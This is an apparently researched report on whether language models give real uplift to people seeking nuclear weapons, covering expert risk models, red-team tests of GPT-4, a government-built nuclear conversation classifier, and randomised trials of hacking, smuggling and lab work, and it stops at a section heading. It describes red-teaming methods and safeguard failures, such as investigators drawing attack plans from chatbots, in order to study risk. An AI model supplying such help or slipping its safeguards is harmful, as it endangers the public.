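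In seven of the nine models, estimated harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it. It fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, where the simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues suspect that part of this fall comes from how the simulated experts stated their uncertainty. They found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor that explained most of the increase.

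In the model of sabotage against a large electricity network, the simulated experts judged that AI at the time couldn't give meaningful help with the most sophisticated code. They expected much more help from an AI that could solve every task in the tests. Estimates made just before AI reaches the level where it helps much more may go out of date quickly, and these estimates used models from 2025.

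The researchers call their results "illustrative" and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, with no working safeguards, and they don't account for improvements in defences.

They also explain why the method would struggle with a new kind of nuclear attack, such as inexperienced hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If nobody attempts this today, the number of attackers and the number of attempts both start at zero, and multiplying them by any factor still gives zero. Forecasters would have to estimate absolute numbers instead, with hardly any history to go on. The same problem would arise in forecasting a novice's attempt to seize a nuclear weapon.

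### Is it better to ask for the total?

In the discussion below *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a shorter account of the nine models, one reader argues that experts would do better to estimate the total harm directly than to split an attack into steps. He points out that more people attack when a crime becomes profitable, and that defenders spend more when they are losing money. Multiplying fixed estimates for the steps leaves out both responses.

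The modellers accept that treating all their parameters as independent is a limitation. Their experts estimate each step of an attack assuming the previous one succeeded, but the number of attacks in the models doesn't depend on how profitable they are. The modellers defend asking narrow questions on the grounds that experts find them easier, and that experts asked for a total may be imagining different attacks. The critic replies that people can agree on every narrow question and still reject the total, in which case they still disagree and the model only makes that harder to see.

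*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the views of 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters who were asked directly about biological risk. The median specialist put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models reached certain abilities. This fivefold increase can't simply be applied to nuclear weapons, where the physical obstacles are greater.

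A direct estimate can account for reactions that a fixed model leaves out, while a list of steps lets readers see which assumptions to challenge. In the invented example, a sceptic can question whether the three barriers would fail independently, an assumption she couldn't see from the forecast of 7.5 in 100 million alone.

### Expertise gets cheaper, materials do not

The usual argument that language models matter less for nuclear weapons than for other threats is based on what makes each weapon hard to obtain. Some weapons are hard to obtain mainly because few people know how to make them, and a model that explains things well reduces that difficulty. Others, including nuclear weapons, also require rare materials, industrial plant or access to a guarded place, which an explanation can't provide.

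In another invented example, one project needs $900,000 of expert labour and $100,000 of materials, while a second needs the same labour and $99 million of materials. If a model provided all the expertise free, the first project would become 90 per cent cheaper and the second less than 1 per cent cheaper. The example understates how much materials can limit a project, because some nuclear materials and all finished weapons are not for sale to the public at any price.

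Bunn argues in *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism* that a technically sophisticated group with enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium could plausibly make a crude bomb, which fits the Vienna specialists' view of the bottleneck. But if a model gave less capable groups the technical skills they lacked, material would be the only remaining obstacle for more groups.

Expertise can also reduce the physical demands of an attack. A better plan may need fewer people, and a persuasive message to an employee may make part of a break-in unnecessary. The argument is therefore strongest for things that knowledge can't replace, such as plutonium, and weaker for barriers that depend on people's judgement.

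It is weakest for a purely digital attack, which needs little beyond computers, a network connection and skill. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so help with code can increase the number of attempts as well as the chance that each succeeds. If the 3.6-fold gain in the invented example came with twice as many attempts, expected harm would be 7.2 times as high. Someone stealing nuclear material can't try again as easily, and a failed attempt may end in arrest or death.

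Even digital crime involves more than technical skill. Some experts on the ransomware panel thought the hardest part of joining an established criminal group was being accepted, which can require money and a reputation. Others expected AI to let newcomers work without such a group.

The cost argument is therefore weakest for one of the four outcomes, disturbing warning or communications. Even there, an air gap or a locked building adds a physical step, and the chance of completing that step must be multiplied by the chances of completing the others.

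## What weapons specialists found when they tested models

Specialists who questioned language models about nuclear weapons have mostly found that the models make public information quicker to find and easier to understand. No published test shows a model helping anyone get past the guards or codes that protect a finished weapon, but the US government keeps the results of its own tests of models on nuclear topics secret. In 2026, tests of models on conventional weapons found much stronger abilities, some of them in models that could run their own code.

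In a typical test, a specialist poses as someone who wants a weapon. She questions the model, follows up the promising answers, and judges whether they are correct and go beyond what she could have found with a search engine. This is a form of red teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses by thinking like an attacker. The tester has to be an expert, because a novice can't tell a correct answer from a plausible but false one. But an expert may overrate an answer because she can fill in gaps that would stop a beginner.

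Testers often use a version of the model with little or no safety training, because a model that refuses every question shows that its safeguards work, but not what it could tell someone who got past them. Safeguards do fail; Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reported that US federal investigators had obtained detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

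### GPT-4 before its release

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before it released GPT-4. More than 50 took part, including specialists in nuclear risks, chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. Each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work, according to *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023). OpenAI gave them several early versions, including one that followed instructions but had minimal safety measures. It didn't focus on the base model, the version produced by the initial training on text, because the experts had found it hard to use.

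Some of the testers examined whether GPT-4 could supply information to people seeking nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They put the same questions to the model and to ordinary search engines. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that the model shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that a "key risk driver" was the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information in a form that non-experts could understand. Testers also thought the model might help an attacker by criticising his plans for acquiring materials.

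OpenAI added that GPT-4 was not enough on its own, because anyone making such a weapon would also need hard-to-get materials and equipment. Many answers were too vague to use, impractical or wrong, and longer answers contained more mistakes. For example, the model repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity. OpenAI expected it to be most useful to people without scientific training, who would also be the least able to notice such errors.

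The hours saved are weak evidence of uplift. The experts chose the questions, and there was no control group of similar people attempting the same task without the model. A few hours also matter little in a project that takes years, unless they let someone finish a step they otherwise could not have finished. Gupta and colleagues later tried to measure that kind of difference in their randomised study of weapons planning.

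Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who studied how AI might cause unintended conflict, ran the tests closest to nuclear command and control. She spent about ten hours with GPT-4, mostly with the version that had few safety measures. She told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, that she looked at whether it could help with disinformation, hacking, and "poisoning" (corrupting) data to disrupt military security and weapons systems. She wanted to know whether it was much more dangerous than Google.

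She concluded that it wasn't, saying the detailed, procedural answers were "a little bit novel" but "I didn't think it was that scary." She sounded more surprised when she spoke to Murgia about cyberattacks on military systems, where she "wasn't expecting it to be quite such a detailed how-to". The two remarks are compatible, because detailed instructions can still fall well short of what an attack requires. Outsiders can't tell how demanding her questions were, since none of the testers Gaulkin contacted would describe the specific tests.

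Kahn and other security testers found that the model's answers became much safer over the months of testing. OpenAI had trained it to refuse malicious requests, so it became less willing to answer them but not less knowledgeable. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle to obtaining such weapons. But he warned that if a version without safety limits became public, "all bets are off", because people could train it further for their own purposes.

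GPT-4's coding ability added little to an attack. Cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some flaws in short pieces of software but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It was less effective than existing tools at complex tasks, such as discovering new flaws.

Models surpassed GPT-4 at this kind of work long ago. In June 2026, a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems within hours, according to an Associated Press report carried in NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. The official cautioned that the model had not necessarily managed to exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had earlier said that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems", attributing this to the head of the National Security Agency. The agency declined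 to comment.

Neither man mentioned nuclear systems. The testers were working with US intelligence agencies, so they presumably had access that outsiders lack. Even so, Kahn's reassuring view of GPT-4's hacking advice can't be applied to 2026 models. OpenAI's point about materials holds up better because it never depended on how good the model was.

### Five ways to help build a weapon

Testers' impressions are hard to compare unless the testers agree on what counts as help. *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production Processes* (Stewart, 2024), written at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, proposed five kinds of contribution a model might make. This table's coding and agency columns are inferences from what each task involves.

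| What the model might do | Does it need coding ability? | Could a model without agency do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Divide production into steps and list what they require | No | Yes |
| Help to solve technical problems as they arise | Usually not | Yes, if a person describes the problem |
| Write code to evaluate a design or simulate a process | Yes | Yes, if a person runs the code |
| Design parts | Often | Partly, if a person checks and corrects the design |
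| Send designs to be manufactured | Some, to connect the services | No |

Stewart thought help with an overall plan would add little, because books and the web probably contain the information already. He considered it disproportionate to block most such answers.

Technical help worried Stewart more. Beginners often fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and seldom write down. He considered it an open question whether a language model could hold such knowledge and pass it on. He also noted that governments control the export of technical assistance with these weapons, so a company whose model gave foreign users such assistance might be breaking the law.

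Stewart expected simulation code to be one of the main ways a model could help, since engineers rely on computer simulation to design nuclear reactors and missiles. But they already have specialist software for this, so he thought models would at first make that software easier to operate and might replace some of it later.

A simulation is useful only if its results are right, and someone has to check them against measurements or experience. A state weapons programme has people who can do that, while a small group probably doesn't. Simple explanations would probably help a novice more than a state, but help with simulation code may therefore be more useful to the state.

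In early 2024, Stewart judged that language models couldn't yet produce working engineering designs, so the bottom two rows of the table were hypothetical. He warned that such limits might disappear quickly. He suggested asking of any worrying output whether it adds to what is already online, whether blocking it would be proportionate, and whether anyone could control it in practice, given that open models are widely available.

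All five contributions concern making a weapon, so they would be of little use to someone trying to steal a finished one or get a crew to accept a false launch order.

### What the government tested in secret

A private company may lack the secret information needed to recognise a dangerous answer, so Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear warheads. NNSA specialists began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

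Anthropic did not disclose what the specialists found because the subject was too sensitive. People who know weapons secrets can best judge whether an answer is dangerous, but they are also the least free to discuss it.

The partners have published more about a safeguard that came out of the testing. After a year, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons development, written so that the company's staff were allowed to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier was running on a limited share of Claude's traffic when the company announced it in August 2025.

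Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, which protected real users' privacy, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so it labelled 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly.

These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. In real use, almost all nuclear conversations are about energy, medicine, history or the news. Suppose 10,000 people discuss nuclear subjects and ten of them want a weapon. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless conversations, it raises about 100 false alarms and catches nine or ten real cases. It would classify about 99 per cent of conversations correctly, but more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

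The test included only about 80 harmless prompts, too few to rule out an error rate like that. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations would make no mistakes on 80 of them almost half the time. In real use, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. Anthropic says a further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from company testers who didn't know it was running.

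None of these numbers measures uplift, because the classifier detects what a conversation is about, not whether the model's answers would help anyone. It could classify every conversation correctly even if the model knew nothing useful, and if it missed only one conversation in a thousand, that one could still do real harm.

Heidy Khlaaf has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She calls the safeguard "security theater" and argues that if Claude never learned nuclear secrets, the classifier has none to protect. This is a good objection to the idea that the classifier keeps secrets in, but it is less persuasive about public information. The testers of GPT-4 and the Vienna specialists both worried that a model might find and combine material that isn't secret.

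The classifier's scope is a more serious limit when the concern is seizure. Anthropic built it to recognise nuclear weapons development, not plans to steal a weapon or interfere with a command network. Stewart also pointed out that someone running an open model can leave the classifier out.

It is unclear how much testing has continued. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* describes the NNSA as leading some of the government's tests of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk. But Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reports that in early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Department of Energy began reviewing all its contracts with the company.

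In June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The testing framework is confidential, and neither side has to publish the results or say that a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*.

The companies' own reports don't necessarily cover nuclear risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear ones, among the areas assessed under the company's scaling policy. Government specialists may have tested the model for nuclear risk anyway, but the public can't know what they found.

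### Targeting and conventional weapons

There is more evidence on conventional weapons, where a company can test its models without access to nuclear secrets. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) covers two kinds of work that normally require trained specialists: identifying and locating people from scattered information, and writing flight software for drones.

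In one test, models without agency had to say where outdoor photographs were taken, using only the picture and what they had learned in training, with no search engine or other tools. Across 6,000 photographs, half of the best model's guesses were within 37 kilometres of the right place.

Anthropic had no human results for the same photographs, so it used published scores from an online game in which people guess locations from street images. The very best players had a median error of 151 kilometres. They could move around the scene, which should have helped them, but they saw different pictures. The comparison therefore suggests that the best models match or beat experts, but it doesn't establish by how much.

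Anthropic also tested open-weight models. One of them, Kimi K3, had a median error of 385 kilometres on the photographs, which put it between expert and more casual players. In a separate test, models with a search tool tried to locate people's homes from a week of their social media posts. Kimi K3's median error was 26 kilometres, compared with 20 for the best model. Attackers could therefore get this ability from open-weight models even if the strongest models were kept under control.

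Another test measured whether models could identify which invented social media accounts belonged to the same person. A typical case had about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview completed its assessment in 11 minutes on average. Anthropic warns that the invented posts were not fully realistic and uses the scores mainly to compare models.

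On the drone tasks, the models worked as agents. Each one wrote flight software, ran it in a simulator, read the results and revised the code, with a fixed number of attempts and no human help. One task was to steer a drone to a vehicle. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts at the easiest level and 20 per cent across all nine levels, and no model could reliably do the hardest ones. Kimi K3 scored 15 per cent at the easiest level and 1.6 per cent overall, though it did well on a simpler task with a stationary target.

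No human engineers attempted the drone tasks, so the scores don't show how the models compare with them. Anthropic also didn't measure uplift directly. It regards the results as a lower bound, because a real user could add internet research, advice and physical trials. This is reasonable for the software, but real hardware also fails in ways that a simulator leaves out. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusions, since it sells closed models and uses the results to argue for more caution about open ones.

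The results on scattered information are the most relevant to nuclear weapons. They support the Vienna specialists' concern about models combining public information, and the photograph test suggests that a model doesn't always need tools to do this. A hostile intelligence service might use the same ability to identify people who work with nuclear weapons. It would still have to recruit or deceive them, and one person would rarely be enough because of the two-person rule.

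The coding results are less relevant because the models could test each version of their software and see how it had failed, whereas someone outside a nuclear command network has no copy to practise on. A state might build an imitation from stolen information, but a novice couldn't. Better drones could also make attackers harder for guards to stop, but the attackers would still need the codes to use any weapon they captured.

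## Trials of people with and without a model

Language models help novices a great deal with difficult questions they can answer at a computer. But trials have found little sign that chatbots let novices complete a whole attack, or a long laboratory procedure, that they couldn't otherwise complete. Nobody has run a trial on stealing a nuclear weapon or forging a launch order. In the closest trial, people wrote plans for smuggling nuclear material, and having a model didn't make the plans materially better.

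In most of these trials, people used models without agency, so the results are directly relevant to the question. But by late 2026, newer models had replaced many of those tested.

### Why researchers assign the model at random

Suppose a driving school notices that pupils who bought its revision app pass more often. The app may have helped them, or the keenest pupils may have bought it. If the school instead tosses a coin to decide who gets the app, the two groups should have about the same number of keen pupils. A difference in pass rates too large to be luck then comes from the app.

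In a randomised trial of a language model, researchers assign some people to a treatment group, which can use the model, and others to a control group, which usually has only the internet. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. A trial lets researchers observe what less expert people do with the model's answers. The specialists who questioned GPT-4 could judge how good its answers were, but they had to guess how such people would use them.

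The comparison is fair only if the control group doesn't use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models on chemical and biological risks, points out that this is harder to ensure than in a drug trial. Volunteers can use a chatbot at home, whereas they usually can't get an experimental drug there. Search engines also increasingly show answers written by AI. If the control group gets such help, the difference between the groups shrinks and the model looks less useful than it is.

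The tasks also need to resemble what an attacker would have to do. Researchers can't ask volunteers to rob a nuclear site, so they use substitutes such as practice computer systems, written plans or a harmless version of a laboratory procedure. Volunteers have less time and a weaker motive than a determined attacker, which could make the measured uplift too small. They also face no police or guards, which could make it too large. After a trial in a biology laboratory, METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, wrote that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real effects.

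Researchers should say in advance which outcome they will use to judge the model's effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. But if they measure 20 unrelated things and the model affects none of them, they have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" result. If they can choose the outcome afterwards, they can report that chance result as an effect of the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of proposed standards, recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5 per cent for new claims about what AI causes.

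All this takes time, and developers don't wait. METR reports that companies released four new leading models while the biology trial was running.

### RAND's trial of hacking exercises

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 and published the results in May 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI tools. Some participants were novices, and others had technical training, including a few with a cybersecurity background.

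The participants attempted three attack chains on practice systems. The exercises covered computer networks, operating system weaknesses, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Sperisen and colleagues, participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours for the exercises.

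AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. But the estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

The results on the harder chains are weak evidence of how much the models helped. Nearly everyone failed, so the number of successes would be about the same whether a model gave no help or a lot of help that still fell short. The trial does show that in 2025 neither group of participants could do these exercises with a chatbot, though agents solved the same exercises a few months later.

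AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and suggest that the models gave novices some combination of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. They found less evidence that AI improved performance at every later step.

Help of this kind may increase the number of people who make a serious attempt more than it increases the chance that any one attempt succeeds. That is a problem for ordinary companies, because many computers are poorly protected and a beginner who persists may eventually find one. RAND advises security teams to prepare for attackers who give up less easily. More attempts matter less for a nuclear weapon, because getting started is not the main obstacle to seizing one. None of the exercises included guards or launch codes.

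Among people who completed an exercise, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences were not significant either. Researchers assigned AI at random, but the finishers in each group may still not be comparable, because AI may have affected who finished. If AI helped some slower novices finish instead of giving up, including them would make the AI group look slower on average, and the true gain in speed could be larger than 2.2 times.

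Safeguards also hindered the people with AI. Half of them had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40 per cent of those, about a fifth of the whole group, needed three or more further attempts. RAND therefore measured how much the models help an ordinary customer, with safeguards working. A group with an unrestricted model might have done better.

### What an insignificant result means

A finding of "no significant uplift" does not mean that there was no uplift. In an invented example, 8 of 40 novices finish an exercise without AI and 15 of 40 finish it with AI. The uplift of 17.5 percentage points is close to what RAND observed for novices on the easiest chain. It is not statistically significant, because the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 37.

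The result is not significant because that range includes zero, but the range also includes the possibility that AI nearly triples the number of people who succeed. Anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release should consider the top of the range as well as whether it includes zero.

More participants would narrow the range. With 160 people in each group and the same percentages, it would be about 8 to 27 points, and the uplift would be statistically significant. RAND had 157 participants and had to divide them by skill as well as by access to AI, so each comparison involved far fewer people.

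Researchers try to avoid this problem by calculating a trial's power, the chance that it will detect a real effect of a given size. To do this they have to guess how many people will succeed, and the guess can be badly wrong. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe a trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. They expected 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the group with models to complete the main work, and they recruited enough people to have about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large.

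The work was much harder than expected, and very few people in either group finished. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, for example from 6.6 per cent of people succeeding to about 12 per cent.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five laboratory tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, but they probably didn't make success five times as likely. The researchers did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance, but a government can still learn more from it than from being told that the result was "not significant".

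*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers state what a trial did and didn't have the statistical power to detect. This matters because a very small trial will usually produce a reassuring result, however dangerous the model is.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study, treats small trials as mainly descriptive rather than as tests for statistical significance. The researchers want to see where people, AI and equipment fail to work together, though they agree that a larger study would reveal more. The pilot had ten participants, five in each group, according to a comparison of earlier work by Gupta and colleagues. Watching ten people closely is a good way to learn where beginners get stuck, but it can't show how much a model changes the risk.

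### Plans for smuggling nuclear material

Gupta and colleagues' study, published in July 2026, is the only one of these trials with a nuclear scenario. Participants wrote plans for acquiring enough material for one weapon and taking it across an international border. The study also had chemical, biological and radiological scenarios. The radiological scenario involved radioactive material but no nuclear explosion.

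The team invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 "red teams" across the four subjects. It divided them into three groups, shown here with their numbers in the nuclear scenario:

- 44 wrote a plan using a search engine but no model.
- 46 wrote a plan with the model from the start.
- 45 wrote a plan without the model on one day, and revised it with the model on another.

The team measured help with writing a plan separately from help with revising one, because a model that is good at improving a draft may not be good at helping someone write one. People had six hours to write a plan, and those who revised theirs had another four.

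Sixty-seven specialists judged the plans without knowing which people had used a model. Staff removed remarks that would have revealed this. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or crime scored each plan, and another expert joined if they disagreed widely. The experts scored each step as if the earlier ones had succeeded.

The team defined "material uplift" before collecting the data. At least one measure had to improve by a tenth or more of its range, and the improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of measures. The same measure had to meet both conditions in both tasks, writing a plan and revising one. No measure in the nuclear scenario met this standard, and only the radiological plans showed material uplift.

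This rule is demanding, and because it is based on percentage points, it can miss a large relative increase in the success of attacks that usually fail. If a model raised a plan's chance of success from 5 to 14 per cent, that chance would nearly triple, but the gain of nine points wouldn't count because it is less than a tenth of a scale from 0 to 100.

The revision test has a different problem, since nobody revised a plan without the model. People given four more hours would probably improve their work anyway, and the study can't separate that improvement from the model's help. This would tend to exaggerate uplift, so it doesn't undermine the negative nuclear result. Requiring uplift in both writing and revising also reduces the risk of a false alarm.

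Gupta and colleagues also asked whether plans written or revised with the model were likely to work. The experts estimated each plan's chance of delivering a weapon or, in the nuclear scenario, the material. The team compared the average with a threshold based on real cases, using whichever group of experts gave the lower estimate.

| Scenario | Material uplift from the model? | Estimated chance of delivery | Threshold from past cases |
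|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 8% | 17% |

For the nuclear plans, the technical experts' average was 8 per cent and the crime and terrorism experts' was 14 per cent, both below the 17 per cent threshold. But that threshold is weakly supported. The team based it on 23 known cases in which someone stole or illegally transferred high-threat nuclear material. The authorities recovered the material in 19 of them, which leaves four possible successes.

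Everyone in those 23 cases already had the material, whereas the participants' plans also had to cover obtaining it. Including failed attempts at theft would lower the threshold, perhaps below 8 per cent, while including undetected thefts would raise it. Even if the 23 cases were a fair sample, there are so few of them that the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 39 per cent. The comparison with the control group is therefore better evidence than the comparison with historical cases.

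The team did not name the model, which its developer had not yet released and participants knew only as "FarSite". Outsiders therefore can't compare it with the leading models of late 2026 or check whether a later version would give the same result. The team reports that the developer changed the model's training and content filters after the trial showed uplift in the radiological scenario, and that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when it was retested.

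In the nuclear scenario, Gupta and colleagues consider help with logistics and avoiding detection more important than help with science. The smuggler doesn't have to build anything, so nuclear physics is of limited use to him. Gupta and colleagues recommend, with medium priority, finding out why the model helped some people reach expert-level plans in a calibration test. Coding ability played no obvious part in any of the steps.

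All the judgements were of written plans, and a plan that sounds convincing may still fail in practice. A real smuggler could also spend months improving a plan that a volunteer had finished in an afternoon. The study is good evidence that this model didn't make novices much better planners in a few hours, but much weaker evidence about what an organised group could do in a year.

### Reading unfamiliar software

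An attacker who obtains a program from a protected system usually has only the finished version, not the code its programmers wrote. Working out what such a program does is called reverse engineering. Defenders do it too, for example to understand a virus. Reverse engineering is one of the software skills a model might supply to someone who lacks it.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026) tested this with 24 experts and 24 novices. Each person studied two practice programs of similar difficulty and had a model's help with one of them, chosen at random. Participants could read the programs but not run them. They wrote an explanation of each, which two researchers marked out of eight.

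The main measure was marks earned per minute. With a model, novices improved by about 98 per cent, and their rate no longer differed significantly from the experts'. The experts hardly improved. This supports the idea that models help beginners most, for which RAND's figures gave only weak evidence.

The improvement among novices is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but not at the 0.5 per cent level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims. With only 24 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference between novices and experts doesn't prove that they were equal. And since the measure divides understanding by time, people could raise their scores by finishing sooner without understanding any more.

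The models were most useful for standard routines that programmers have documented publicly. They correctly named 85 per cent of these, compared with 66 per cent for people. On the rest of the code they did no better than people. Experts with a model got through some standard routines more than twice as fast but spent longer on parts unique to the program, so they gained little overall. A specialised military system presumably has more unique parts than a practice exercise, so the novices' gain might be smaller there.

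The models also misled people. Three participants reported a security flaw that didn't exist after a model suggested it, and they spent more than three times the average time on the relevant parts of the program. Nobody working without a model invented a flaw in this way. People who asked the models to look for flaws tended to get lower marks, although this may be partly because struggling participants asked more often.

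The models made invented flaws more common but didn't increase mistakes in general. Ten explanations written with a model and ten written without one contained a misunderstanding. People didn't need much practice with models to benefit from them, since those who had often used models for this kind of work did no better than those who rarely had. Of the ten people who did best with a model, nine usually asked it about each part of the program when they first read that part and didn't keep returning with more questions.

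Basque and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o. Models have since become much better at finding real flaws, so the false alarms are probably less common now. But a novice who can't tell a real flaw from an invented one still has to test it. Testing is easy on a practice system, but on a guarded one a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

### From the screen to the laboratory

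Two biology studies show how much less models can help when people have to work with their hands. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems on a computer. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that both had taken. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, 5.2 per cent of the novices with models completed the main sequence of work, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. The models did help people get further before they failed, and for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more of the AI group completed the step. But both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does. The studies are not directly comparable,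 because the tasks were different and Zhang and colleagues assigned only some of their participants at random. The laboratory trial was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

The gap is a reason to be cautious about question-and-answer tests. A high score may show that a model can give the right procedure, but not that a beginner could carry it out.

On the computer tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who were using them. The novices apparently didn't know how to use the models well, or didn't recognise a good answer. Safeguards were not the main reason, since 89.6 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information. An attacker with the same problem would gain less from a chatbot than the model's own test scores suggest, and might do better by letting the model do the computer work.

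## How much coding ability and agency each add

Coding ability helps an attacker most when the model can also run its code, see what went wrong and try again. A model that only answers can write programs and explain other people's, but a person has to run them and report the results. By December 2026, agents could take over well-protected simulated company networks without human help. But no security staff were monitoring those simulations, which resemble office networks more than the systems that carry nuclear orders.

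### Four software abilities

"Good at coding" can mean at least four things, and a serious attack on a computer system might need all of them.

| Ability | Everyday comparison | Can a model supply it by answering alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program to order | Writing a recipe for a dish someone describes | Mostly, though a person has to run the program |
| Understanding unfamiliar code | Working out what a machine does from its parts | Yes, if a person can supply the code |
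| Finding a flaw in the code | Noticing that a door doesn't quite latch | Partly, because someone has to test each suggestion |
| Pursuing a long operation while correcting mistakes | Renovating a house, with surprises behind every wall | No, but it can plan the work and advise at each step |

A chatbot is well suited to writing programs on request, because most of the work is done once it answers. Sperisen and colleagues note that unskilled attackers used to depend on more skilled people for programs, even to exploit flaws that were already public. A model can now write those programs for them. But the program may still fail on the target computer, and a novice may not understand why.

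Models can also explain unfamiliar code in a chat window, if the attacker has the code to show them. In the reverse-engineering trial, models helped novices even though nobody could run the programs. Models have improved since then. According to the AI security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88 per cent of the tasks in one reverse-engineering test at the first attempt.

A chatbot can point to a suspicious part of a program, but someone has to test the idea, whereas an agent can test its own suggestions and discard the bad ones. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 security challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

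A long operation is harder to complete through answers alone. Suppose it has 32 steps, and the model's instructions are right 95 per cent of the time at each one. If nobody can correct a mistake, the operation succeeds about 19 per cent of the time. If the attacker notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, it succeeds about 92 per cent of the time. The second figure assumes that a failed step does no harm, which may not be true on a guarded system.

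A person using a chatbot without tools can still correct mistakes by pasting each result back into the conversation. If an operation takes 500 commands and each exchange takes two minutes, that is nearly 17 hours of copying and pasting. An expert would know which results mattered and could skip many of these exchanges. A novice who types whatever the model writes is in effect running a slow agent, because the model chooses the steps. Taking away a model's tools may therefore slow a patient attacker without stopping him.

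### RAND's repeat with agents

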